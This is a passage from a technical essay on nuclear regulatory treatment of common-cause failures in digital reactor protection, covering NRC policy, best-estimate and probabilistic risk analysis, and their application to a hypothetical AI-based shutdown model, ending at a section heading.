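Regulators worried about common-cause failure before reactors had digital protection. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked manufacturers to check their designs for failures that could disable several channels at once. Two years later it published general design criteria and admitted that they were unfinished. The matters not yet properly defined included "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", but applicants still had to consider them.

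Applications for digital protection systems began to arrive in the 1970s (Dorman, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, 2022). Software made the problem of common-cause failures worse because redundant channels could now run identical copies of one program. In 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a four-part policy. The commissioners accepted most of it but relaxed some details (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *SECY-22-0076, Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, 2022). They wanted realistic analysis because they classed these failures as "beyond design-basis", meaning possible accidents that designers judged too unlikely to consider fully. They also dropped a requirement that the manual controls be safety-grade.

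Under the 1993 policy, if an assumed failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or compensating for its loss. In 2022, Dorman, then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to argue that a particular backup was unnecessary. The commissioners approved the request, with edits, in May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, told the staff that the unchanged parts of the 1993 policy remained in force.

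The policy now has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the defense in depth and diversity of the whole plant with the digital system installed, and show that it has found and addressed the weaknesses. The effort should match the system's importance to risk.
2. The applicant must analyze each postulated common-cause failure by best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The assessment must show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it isn't significant to risk. If it is significant and no other measure is demonstrably adequate, the plant must have a diverse backup.
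4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. An applicant may propose something else if the plant would be as safe.

In December 2025 the NRC proposed a regulation that would require designers of safety systems to address common-cause failures. The proposal, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), treats the 2023 policy as the current way for designers to show that they have done so.

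### Why the shutdown model couldn't skip the analysis

An applicant doesn't have to analyze a failure that it can show it has eliminated. Testing is one way to show this, but the NRC expects the tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. An engineer could test every combination for a circuit with ten on-off switches, which has 1,024, but not for the shutdown model, which has about 10⁶⁰² possible inputs.

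The owner could also build diversity into the system by putting a separately trained model in channel B, but would then have to show that the two models aren't vulnerable to the same failures. The models also must not share engineering tools whose failure could affect both, which would presumably rule out a shared program for labeling the training data.

The guidance also mentions watchdog timers, devices that put the equipment into a safe state without relying on the system's own software. A watchdog timer could catch a locked-up processor, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists among the new ways software can fail silently, but it wouldn't catch a model that keeps running normally while classifying a dangerous reactor as safe.

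### Three events with both channels silent

For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant assumes that both channels fail. Each calculation starts from realistic values for power, temperature, pressure and flow. The applicant treats equipment that the failure doesn't affect as available, and needn't assume a second accident at the same time.

Suppose the coolant pumps in the invented reactor stop at full power, and neither channel orders a shutdown. The pressure rises by 1.5 bar a second. The cold-water spray depends on the same pumps, so it has stopped too. The backup acts when the pressure has been over its limit, say 170 bar, for five continuous seconds, and the rods take another three seconds to stop the rise. The pressure therefore peaks at

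170 + 1.5 × (5 + 3) = 182 bar.

If the pipes can hold 190 bar, they survive. Suppose the backup also acts when the coolant level is low, and the accident analysis contains two more events:

| Event | What acts if both channels are silent | Calculated outcome | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coolant pumps stop | Backup, on high pressure | Pressure peaks at 182 bar | Yes |
| Slow leak at low power | Backup, on low coolant level | The core stays covered with water | Yes |
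| Steam pipe breaks | Operators, after four minutes | Fuel damage begins after 90 seconds, and the release exceeds the dose guideline | No |

The broken steam pipe cools the water in the reactor, which raises the power while the pressure falls. Neither of the backup's triggers responds to that. The owner could add a third trigger for high power and repeat the calculation. The analysis has exposed a weakness in the plant even though nobody has explained why two trained models would miss the broken pipe.

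The acceptance limits depend on the type of event. For disturbances that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as a stopped pump, the radiation release must not exceed 10% of the NRC's dose guideline, and the coolant system must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the limit is the full guideline, and the accident must not breach the containment building. These limits apply to the whole plant's response, so it doesn't matter which system keeps the plant within them.

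### How pessimistic should the inputs be?

Traditional accident analysis uses deliberately pessimistic inputs. For the stopped pumps, an analyst might assume that the backup's pressure sensor reads 3 bar too low and that the pressure rises by 2.5 bar a second. The backup's count would then start at a true pressure of 173 bar, and the peak would be 173 + 2.5 × 8 = 193 bar, so the same plant would fail. An applicant may also use pessimistic inputs for an assumed common-cause failure, but has little reason to if realistic ones are enough.

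Since 1988, the NRC has allowed a middle course for calculations of emergency cooling after a loss of coolant. The older rules prescribe pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate of the time. Under the newer option, called best-estimate plus uncertainty, the applicant uses a realistic model but must also calculate how uncertain its result is. The applicant must then show a high probability, usually 95%, of staying within limits such as 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

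A common method is to run the model 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. If all 59 results are acceptable, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are acceptable, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The same reasoning applies to a series of tests without a failure.

The three approaches could give these results for the stopped pumps, where the limit is 190 bar:

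| Approach | Inputs | Peak pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | Sensor 3 bar low, rise of 2.5 bar a second | 193 bar |
| Best-estimate | Accurate sensor, rise of 1.5 bar a second | 182 bar |
| Best-estimate plus uncertainty | 59 random draws | 188 bar in the worst run |

The policy on digital failures calls for only the middle row. A single realistic calculation doesn't show whether 182 bar is safely below the limit or whether one run in five would exceed it.

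The NRC accepts less margin because it considers the failure very unlikely. But it also says in its guidance that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, which weakens this reason. If 100 reactors each used two copies of the shutdown model, both copies would miss a demand at one of the reactors about once a decade, which is too often to treat as remote.

Pessimistic inputs can also hide a problem. In the accident where the pressure cycled around its limit, the spray kept interrupting the backup's five-second count. An analyst who assumed that the spray had failed would calculate that the pressure rises steadily and the backup acts in time. A realistic analysis would include the working spray and could reveal the cycling, but only if a disturbance of that kind was on the list.

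### Why the cause matters less

Mislabeled leaks, a defect in a purchased base model and a cause nobody has thought of can each prevent both channels from ordering a shutdown. The analysis starts by assuming this failure, so nobody has to identify its cause or estimate the beta factor. An unlisted cause still matters if it also affects something the analysis assumes will work, such as the backup or the operators' displays.

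This is a large advantage for a trained model. The two engineers who disagreed by a factor of a hundred about the risk from unlisted causes would both get 182 bar, and so would a developer who claimed that better training had made joint failures a hundred times rarer.

The NRC's staff have been reluctant to accept such claims even for conventional software. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to be confident in calculated probabilities of digital common-cause failure. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not approve an argument that a design technique had lowered that probability. *RIL-1101* (2014), a draft from the NRC's research staff, gives the related reason that fault trees and similar techniques become ineffective when engineering mistakes are spread throughout a system, and that the causes of such mistakes are often hard to find.

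### Events that aren't in the accident analysis

An applicant who assumes the failure does not need to list its causes, but still needs a list of events. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, conceded this when it objected to draft NRC guidance. The draft said someone should independently confirm that certain hazard analyses were "correct and complete". The institute answered that accident analysis had never covered everything that might happen at a plant. It covers the most credible events and those severe enough to stand in for milder ones.

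In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff replied that plants need diversity because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failure. An applicant who wants less diversity therefore has to justify more confidence in the design. The final guidance calls for an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete", which leaves reviewers to decide what is sufficient.

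The institute's argument about severe events is reasonable when the normal protection works, but less reliable when it has failed. In the invented reactor, a fast rise in pressure triggers the backup within seconds, but a milder disturbance that holds the pressure at 169 bar for an hour never triggers it and could overheat the fuel in that time. If analysts chose the events on the assumption that the protection channels would work, they may have left out the milder one.

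The list of events may also change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed formal definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency's chairman hoped the commissioners would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. If the new definitions removed events from plants' accident analyses, the best-estimate route would cover fewer cases.

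### Failures other than silence

An analyst who assumes only that the system fails to respond would miss failures in which it does something wrong. The NRC tells reviewers to look for these too, and notes that a partial response can be worse than none. If only one part of an emergency cooling system starts but the display shows the whole system running, operators may take longer to notice and correct the problem than if nothing had started.

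Reviewers also consider needless actions, but only as the start of an accident, not during one that began another way. This simplification is reasonable for equipment that fails independently of what the plant is doing, but less so for a trained model, which is more likely to go wrong when its inputs are unfamiliar, as they are during an accident. Suppose a model controlled the cooling valves as well as the shutdown. A leak could produce readings unlike anything in its training data and lead it to close the wrong valve. Neither an analysis of a leak in which the model fails to act nor an analysis of a valve wrongly closed during normal operation would cover this.

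An applicant can assume each of the shutdown model's four wrong outputs in turn and calculate the result, but couldn't do the same for a model that writes advice to the operators.

The method also doesn't measure how often the backup works, because the calculation treats it as available. In this invented example, the backup fails on 1 demand in 100. If it failed on 1 in 10, accidents would be ten times as frequent, but the calculated peak pressure would still be 182 bar. Reviewers have to judge separately whether the backup is reliable enough.

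### Diverse backups

A backup can be a system the plant already has, a new one, or an action by the operators. It must be good enough to work under accident conditions, but it doesn't need to meet the standards for safety equipment. It may do a different job from the system that failed, as long as the plant stays within its limits. Some plants have a separate system for disturbances in which the normal shutdown fails, and an owner can rely on it if the same defect couldn't disable both systems.

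Operators count as a backup only if they can act in time, and the applicant has to show that the action is feasible and reliable. A four-minute response is too slow for the broken steam pipe. The manual controls should also connect to the equipment downstream of the digital system, so that a failed computer can't block the operators' command.

The displays need the same care. If the operators' screen showed the model's assessment of the reactor, the error that kept the model from responding would also make the screen show no problem. Separate displays don't help if they read from the same blocked pressure line. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considers it an important principle in its own right that manual controls should not depend on software.

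Requiring diversity has drawbacks. Some owners have put off digital upgrades because of concerns about common-cause failure, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that spare parts and technical support for their analog equipment are running out. A plant that keeps its analog equipment to avoid an unpredictable software failure can therefore end up with more equipment failures of familiar kinds.

### The simplest technology that prevents harm

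*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), applies similar reasoning to AI. The regulators describe it as a set of principles, not requirements or guidance. They favor technology simple enough for engineers to understand how it fails. They suggest that in many applications, an effective way to manage the risk of AI may be to pair it with the simplest possible technology that prevents unknown failures from causing harm.

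The simple device can be much cruder than the model because it only has to act before the damage starts. A pressure switch, for example, can't recognize the early signs of a slow leak or tell a harmless fluctuation from a dangerous one. The model could still be worth having if it stopped the reactor earlier, with less strain on the equipment. Without such a benefit, the owner would do better to install only the switch, and the regulators warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

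They also discuss an AI system that helps operators make decisions in the control room. No standard directly covers such a system, so they would expect the plant's owner to find the standards that apply to control rooms and software, identify what those leave out, and deal with the remaining risk. The owner could use a conventional system to help with this, for example by keeping the old alarm panel beside a model that summarizes forty alarms. If the summary omitted a stuck relief valve, the panel would still show it, but operators would have to check the panel to notice.

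### When no such backup exists

Some failures happen too fast for another system to intervene, and others leave nothing simple to measure. If a model checks X-ray images of welds and misses a crack, no switch can detect the mistake, and the pipe may not break for years. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC put tools for designing or maintaining safety systems in a category where people have time to check the output before using it. They ask for a thorough check because an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety. The check is then the only protection, and it may be as hard as the original task.

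A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Inserting the control rods nearly always makes a reactor safer, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, because switching off its controls would cause an accident. The backup would have to fly the plane, which makes it far more complicated than a pressure switch.

Even where a backup exists, an AI system elsewhere in the plant can increase how often the backup is needed. The three regulators describe a system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and some of those trips shut down the reactor and place more demands on its protection. If demands rose from one a year to five, the invented reactor would have five times as many accidents. A best-estimate analysis wouldn't show the increase, because the plant would respond to each trip exactly as before.

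The regulators accept that some AI failures will be tolerable without a backup. A robot that handles hazardous material in a sealed box might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the robot spares workers. If a failure would have severe consequences that conventional technology can't prevent, the regulators think using AI would be very hard to justify until engineers can verify that it is reliable.

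## Risk-informed decisions with an incomplete model

In the best-estimate analysis, the hypothetical reactor's peak pressure is 182 bar whether its two channels fail together once a decade or once in a million years. An owner who thinks that difference should matter has to include the frequency of such failures in the argument, and that frequency comes from a PRA that may omit some of the ways the model can fail. The NRC has a procedure for using these estimates without relying on them alone.

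### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

A regulator making a risk-based decision judges a change solely by comparing its calculated risk with a limit. In a risk-informed decision, the regulator also weighs other considerations, and so can refuse a change even if its calculated risk is low.

George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who served on the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, defended the risk-informed approach in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, a working paper (Apostolakis, 2003) later published in *Risk Analysis* (Apostolakis, 2004). He insisted that responsible organizations never base decisions on the numbers alone. In his account, an industry first distrusts PRA, then uses it to find weaknesses, and only later uses it to relax requirements that add little to safety. U.S. nuclear regulators began relaxing requirements this way in 1998, about 25 years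 after the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Apostolakis conceded that no formal method existed for combining risk results with traditional safety requirements, so decision-makers relied on their own judgment to combine them, as they still do.

### The five principles and the thresholds

The NRC published its procedure in 1998 as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current edition is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies when the owner of a water-cooled reactor wants to change the plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments under which the plant operates. The NRC expects such a change to satisfy five principles:

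1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner has asked for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

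The thresholds belong to the principle about small increases:

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency | The NRC's usual response |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10⁻⁶ a year | Considers the change without requiring the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ a year | Considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Above 10⁻⁵ a year | Does not normally consider the change |

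If a plant's total already appears to be well above 10⁻⁴, the owner may have to explain why it isn't reducing the risk, even when the increase is below 10⁻⁶. A second set of thresholds, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can take shelter or leave.

The NRC says it could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk, but it chose a stricter policy because the calculations are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. Under this policy, an owner also shouldn't offset a higher risk from common disturbances with a lower risk from rare ones such as earthquakes, even if the total risk falls.

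### How defense in depth, margins and monitoring cover omissions

For reactors, the NRC counts four layers of defense: a design that avoids disturbances, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building, and emergency measures such as evacuation. It values these layers partly because they protect against "unknown and unforeseen" failures, which neither the PRA nor the traditional analysis includes. A containment building can hold in radioactivity whether the core melted because of a mislabeled leak or for a reason nobody had imagined. Because the PRA leaves out unforeseen failures, the owner can't use its results as the only evidence that a change leaves the layers in reasonable balance.

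Reviewers also ask whether a change introduces a new shared cause of failure, makes an existing one more likely, adds a coupling factor or weakens a defense. Suppose the owner of the invented reactor wants to replace two sets of relays with two copies of the shutdown model. The copies share their training data, which is a new coupling factor. A reviewer can see this without knowing β, the share of each channel's failures that disable both channels.

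The NRC also prefers equipment to procedures. If the owner proposed to remove the backup and have operators watch the pressure instead, reviewers would have grounds to object no matter how small the calculated increase in risk was.

Safety margins work in a similar way. The plant must meet the applicable codes and its own accident limits, or the owner must show that any new limits leave enough room for uncertainty. In the calculation for stopped coolant pumps, the pressure peaks at 182 bar and the pipes can hold 190. If the pressure rises by 1.5 bar a second, the plant can tolerate about five more seconds of delay in moving the rods, whatever causes it, but the margin doesn't help if the rods never move.

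Monitoring is meant to reveal a mistake in the analysis before it causes an accident, but the shutdown model faces too few real demands for that. For equipment that rarely operates under accident conditions, the NRC accepts substitute evidence, such as performance in tests that resemble an accident. The owner could run simulated demands every week, within the limits of the simulator, and record the model's needless orders.

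The NRC's main concern at this stage is a change that affects a large class of equipment and causes many unexpected failures. Where uncertainty is high, it expects owners to introduce such changes gradually. The owner could put the model in channel A and keep the relays in channel B for several years, so that an error in the model alone couldn't disable both channels. If a hundred plants installed the same update on the same day, one error in it could affect all of them at once.

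### The two channels against the thresholds

The earlier calculations gave the invented reactor between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, depending on β. Suppose that every accident damages the core and that the old relays never failed, so the whole figure counts as an increase:

| β | Increase in core damage frequency | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ a year | Far below the lower threshold |
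| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year | Below the lower threshold |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ a year | At the upper threshold |

The change crosses the lower threshold when β is about 0.1. Nobody has measured β for this model, and published values fall on both sides of 0.1. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment gave roughly 0.055, which would mean an increase of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Idaho National Laboratory's value of 0.429 for a group of eight processors would mean an increase of 4 × 10⁻⁶. An owner would have to calculate the plant's total risk if they used the second value, but not if they used the first.

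Averaging over the possible values of β doesn't remove the difficulty. The NRC compares mean values with its thresholds, so an analyst could weight each value of β by its probability. If the analyst gives β a 95% chance of being 0.05 and a 5% chance of being 1, the mean is just below the 10⁻⁶ threshold. If the chance that β is 1 rises to 6%, the mean is just above it. No evidence about the shutdown model could distinguish a 5% chance from a 6% chance.

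The NRC also asks owners to test whether the result changes under other reasonable assumptions. It considers an alternative reasonable if experts broadly accept it and it has at least as sound a basis as the original assumption. For two identical, deterministic models that read the same sensors, a β near 1 has a much sounder basis than 0.05. An owner who submitted the lower figure would have to explain why the copies would fail separately.

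If β is 1, the second model adds no protection, so the increase depends on how often one model fails. To keep the increase below 10⁻⁶ with the same backup, that model must fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. Supporting that claim would take the roughly 30,000 representative, failure-free demands calculated earlier.

Between the thresholds, the plant's total matters, which also comes from an incomplete list. Suppose the PRA gives a total of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If the omitted risk is twice the calculated risk, the true total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. The owner could add an event for unknown causes to the fault tree, but would have to choose its probability. For known omissions, the NRC suggests stricter thresholds as one alternative to extending the analysis.

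### When a bound is enough

An owner can avoid estimating β by assuming that both channels always fail. If the reactor still meets the threshold, the argument about their dependence doesn't affect the decision.

Drouin and colleagues require a bounding calculation to cover the worst credible outcome and to use a frequency at least as high as the true one. They distinguish it from a conservative calculation, which is pessimistic but which the true risk could still exceed. For example, assuming that operators have a high chance of error is conservative, while assuming that they always fail gives a bound.

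With both channels failed, only the backup remains, and it fails on 1 demand in 100. The contribution to core damage frequency is then the frequency of the demand multiplied by 0.01:

| How often the demand occurs | Contribution with both channels failed |
| --- | --- |
| Once in 100,000 years | 10⁻⁷ a year |
| Once in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁶ a year |
| Once a year | 10⁻² a year |

For a demand expected once in 100,000 years, the bound is a tenth of the lower threshold. The owner could use the shutdown model for that demand without knowing β, or even how often one model fails. For a yearly demand, the bound is a thousand times the upper threshold. The bound assumes that the model never works, so the model may still be safe, but the owner needs evidence about it, a better backup or a different use for it.

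The owner might leave the common disturbances to conventional equipment and use the model only for a rare one that the relays handle badly. The risk calculation then depends on how often the rare disturbance occurs and how reliable the backup is. Engineers can study both without examining the model's internals.

An analyst could divide the yearly demand into 100,000 narrowly defined kinds, each expected once in 100,000 years. Each kind would have a bound of 10⁻⁷ a year and look negligible, but the bounds would still add up to 10⁻² a year. Drouin and colleagues guard against this by also limiting the total contribution of everything left out. A single omitted accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all the omitted sequences together less than 5%.

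A bound can also be too crude to guide repairs. If an analyst assumes that every fire destroys everything in the room, fires may look like the plant's biggest problem only because nobody studied them carefully. Drouin and colleagues therefore recommend bounds mainly for showing that a contribution to risk is small.

### What escapes the bound

Drouin and colleagues define a bound in terms of the known possible outcomes. In their example, an analyst who studies pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches hasn't bounded the risk from all breaks, because a smaller or larger one could be worse. For the shutdown model, assuming that both channels stay silent covers every cause of silence, but it doesn't cover a model that does something else.

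The model might cause the demand. Suppose it also controls the cooling valves and wrongly closes one once every ten years, causing the disturbance that the owner expected once in 100,000 years. The same error makes both channels classify the reactor as safe, so the backup is again the only protection. This contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year, ten thousand times the calculated bound of 10⁻⁷. The bound was calculated correctly, but with the demand frequency of a plant in which the model didn't control the valves.

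The model might also disable the backup. Suppose the backup gets its pressure readings over the same network as the channels, and a malfunction in the model's software floods that network with data whenever the rare disturbance occurs. The backup then fails every time, and the contribution rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ a year. If the model both closed the valve and disabled the backup, the expected frequency would be one accident every ten years.

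The owner could extend the bound by assuming that the backup fails too, but then every demand would lead to an accident, and the bound would equal the frequency of the demand, which is 10⁻⁵ a year for the rare disturbance. The bound would still be wrong if the model could cause that disturbance.

Separation is a better remedy. If the model's only connection to the plant is a wire that can only trigger a shutdown, the model can't close a valve or block the backup's readings. Engineers can check this from a wiring diagram, which is much easier than listing what the model might have learned. They also have to check for less direct connections, such as managers cutting maintenance on the backup because the model has worked well for years. The wiring diagram wouldn't show this, but the 1 in 100 figure for the backup would no longer be correct.

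### The case for using risk results

PRA is most clearly useful for deciding what to fix. Apostolakis describes an early study of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. The PRA attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which weren't on the critical list.

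An assessment can improve a design even if nobody trusts the exact numbers. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, analysts found during construction that vapor could collect and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. Engineers added a vent and limited how long any item could stay in the airlock. Knowing that the scenario was important to workers' safety was enough to justify these changes without a precise estimate of its frequency.

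Comparisons between designs can also remain valid despite some omissions. In the earlier example, replacing two of four identical models with a different one reduced the accident frequency from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Suppose the analysts missed a blocked pressure line that adds 10⁻⁵ a year to the frequency for each design. The true frequencies would then be 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The second design is still better by 6 × 10⁻⁶, but its accident frequency is about two-thirds of the first design's instead of one-third. If the omitted failure affects only the design with two kinds of model, perhaps through the software that connects them, the ranking could reverse.

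Supporters also want to spend less on minor risks. Apostolakis cites an NRC study that found safety significance in only 1% of the cases in which plants had departed from their design basis in 1998. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) that average core damage frequency at American plants fell tenfold between 1992 and 2020, and credits risk-informed programs. The drop is encouraging, but the frequencies are calculated from PRAs, so an accident missing from the PRAs in both years wouldn't affect the comparison. Other changes at the plants over those 28 years may also have contributed.

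A year before the NRC expanded its policy on digital equipment, the institute's Alan Campbell made the industry's case in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (2022). He argued that the old policy dated from a time when the nuclear industry had little experience with digital systems and few standards for developing software. Both had improved, he wrote, but owners still had to pay for diverse equipment that made plants more complicated. He wanted owners to choose protections according to the risk of each failure, with diversity as one option.

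Campbell's best argument is that diverse systems built to the same wrong requirement will make the same mistake. He cites research in which mistakes in requirements were the leading contributor to the nuclear events examined. In the accident where the pressure cycles around its limit, for example, a different kind of model would also have withdrawn its orders. Campbell recommends hazard analyses such as STPA to find such mistakes.

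He also reports that digital upgrades at one utility cut the shutdowns associated with three kinds of feedwater and turbine control by 95%, 83% and 74%. Fewer disturbances lead to fewer demands on the protection system. If all the demands on the invented reactor came from a control system like the best of these, a 95% cut would reduce its accident frequency from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, even with β at 1.

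But these upgrades were to conventional systems outside the plants' safety equipment. Campbell's argument also relies on mature methods for developing software and finding its faults, so the case for relaxing diversity is weaker for a trained model.

### The case against, and the replies

Omitting hazards can only lower a calculated total risk, so a regulator who compares that total with a limit is probably using a number that is too small. A calculated increase in risk can be wrong in either direction, because it is the new system's risk minus the old system's, and hazards omitted from the old system's analysis make the difference look too large. When a trained model replaces relays that have decades of operating experience behind them, most of the omissions are likely to be in the analysis of the new system, and the increase will look too small.

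Apostolakis replies that uncertainty exists whether or not anyone performs a PRA. Before the *Reactor Safety Study*, experts thought that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The study estimated a much higher frequency than they had expected and found that the consequences would often be less severe. It also identified a path, missed by traditional analysis, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building. This is a persuasive defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show how far below a limit the result should be.

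Thresholds can also make the numbers look more precise than they are. The difference between 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ has no physical meaning, but an owner has a strong reason to revise an assumption until the result falls below 10⁻⁶. The NRC replies that the thresholds are deliberately approximate, and that it examines an application more closely as the result approaches a threshold. But where owners may approve certain changes themselves, they must treat the threshold as a strict limit.

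Apostolakis adds that experienced analysts look at the main scenarios and the uncertainties, and become more suspicious as the reported probability gets lower. He wants independent experts to review every assessment before anyone uses it. Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, objects that such replies depend on telling good assessments from bad ones, which is itself a "black art".

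Apostolakis wrote the best-known defense of risk-informed decisions, but he listed software failures among the things that PRA handled badly or not at all. He praised analysts for not rushing to use models that treat software as a black box and give it a failure rate "based on dubious assumptions". He thought that traditional methods, such as extensive testing and diverse software, should protect against software errors. The invented reactor's 1 in 1,000 is a failure rate for a black box, so his defense gives it little support.

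Perhaps the most serious objection is that risk numbers can justify removing the layers that protect against ignorance. Suppose the owner of the invented reactor wants to save money by removing the backup. The result depends on β:

| | With the backup | Without it | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0 | 10⁻⁸ a year | 10⁻⁶ a year | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year |
| β = 1 | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻³ a year | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year |

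If the analysts assume that the channels fail independently, the calculated increase in risk from removing the backup is just below the lower threshold. If the channels always fail together, the increase is about a hundred times the upper threshold. The backup therefore looks least valuable in the PRA when the analysts have overlooked the failures it is meant to catch.

The NRC's reply is that passing the risk threshold isn't enough. The backup is the only different means of shutting the reactor down automatically, so reviewers could refuse its removal under defense in depth without settling the value of β. This is a good reply if reviewers apply that principle independently of the risk calculation, but a weaker one if they treat a small calculated increase in risk as evidence that the layer wasn't needed. The guide's test is whether a change "significantly" weakens a layer, and reviewers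 must judge what is significant.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) make a broader criticism in *Beyond the Triplet*, with AI as their main example. They argue that the emphasis on quantification pushes aside concerns that analysts can't express as numbers, and that calling a danger a "risk" can lead to lengthy analysis while the danger remains, with the burden of proof on whoever claims it is unacceptable. In reactor licensing, though, an owner who wants a change has to justify it. The criticism is more convincing where a company needs no license to begin.

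### Part 53 and the July 2026 proposal

Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses PRA to judge changes to existing plants. Part 53, a new rule that the NRC affirmed on March 25, 2026, makes PRA central to approving new ones. It offers an optional way to license reactors, including designs that don't use water as a coolant. The rule took effect on April 29, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

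In *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), Tison Campbell, a lawyer at K&L Gates, writes that PRA mostly supplements other requirements under the older rules, but is central under Part 53 to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security. It is expected to cover external hazards, interactions between several reactors on one site, and risks from new fuels and coolants. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets.

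The NRC says that owners don't have to show continuously that they are meeting these targets. A plant presumably wouldn't break the rule as soon as its analysts found a new scenario. This is sensible, because the opposite policy would discourage them from looking for new ones.

The NRC (2026) expects the rule to make licensing faster, simpler and cheaper while keeping safety a priority. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports the rule, argues in *Part 53* that developers will no longer have to fit new designs into rules written for large water-cooled reactors. It adds that the next test is whether developers use the rule and whether it changes licensing in practice.

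A PRA for a new design, however, is based on less operating experience than one for a reactor type that has run for decades. The NRC also has not finalized its guide for judging such assessments, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*. The NRC first issued the guide for trial use in 2022. The trial period ended in May 2024, and in August 2026 the NRC reissued the guide with few changes, still for trial use.

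Independent review may shrink at the same time. Under the presidential order behind the NRC's current revisions, the agency must reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and send it only "novel or noteworthy" issues. A trained model in a protection system would surely qualify for now, but later copies of an approved design might not, even if the model had been retrained.

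The revisions go well beyond Part 53. Power Magazine describes the NRC's July 2026 proposal as a 553-page rule that combines decades of modernization. The objection about removing layers applies to its planned focus on "credible" events. If an applicant could drop an event from the accident analysis because its calculated frequency was low, an error in that frequency would remove a safeguard against other errors. The proposal's supporters could fairly answer that analyzing incredible events leaves less time for likelier ones, but setting events aside on this basis requires a reliable way to tell the two apart.

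### The NRC's review of its rules for AI

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its existing rules could handle AI. A contractor's report on this question, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary of the report, the existing framework is "generally sufficient", but some areas may need clarification or more guidance.

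Those areas include much of what a risk-informed decision about the shutdown model would need. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the contractor identified 71 guides with potential gaps, in eight categories. Some guides imply that a person will carry out an action. Others, on testing before a plant starts up or on periodic testing and monitoring afterward, may not account for AI. The contractor recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic tests for rare events, and designs that fail safely. It also found that existing AI standards from professional societies didn't readily fill the gaps.

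An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond. It preferred to issue staff guides, research reports or a general guide on AI rather than start a new regulation, revise the old guides one by one, rely on outside standards or change nothing. It recommended starting with specific uses, such as equipment monitoring, and choosing the form of guidance to suit each one. In November 2026, the NRC's web page on AI, which by then called it "super intelligence" or "SI", still described the 2024 assessment as a foundation for future work on guidance.

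Calling the present rules "generally sufficient" therefore means that an owner could apply under them to install the shutdown model, though the owner and the NRC might still disagree about what evidence to submit. Dennis notes that applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to assess completeness without guidance, and that early meetings and shared drafts have helped. For the shutdown model, the owner and the NRC would have to use those meetings to settle which rare demands the tests must include and how to tell whether the simulator represents them properly.

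## Probabilistic risk assessment of general-purpose AI

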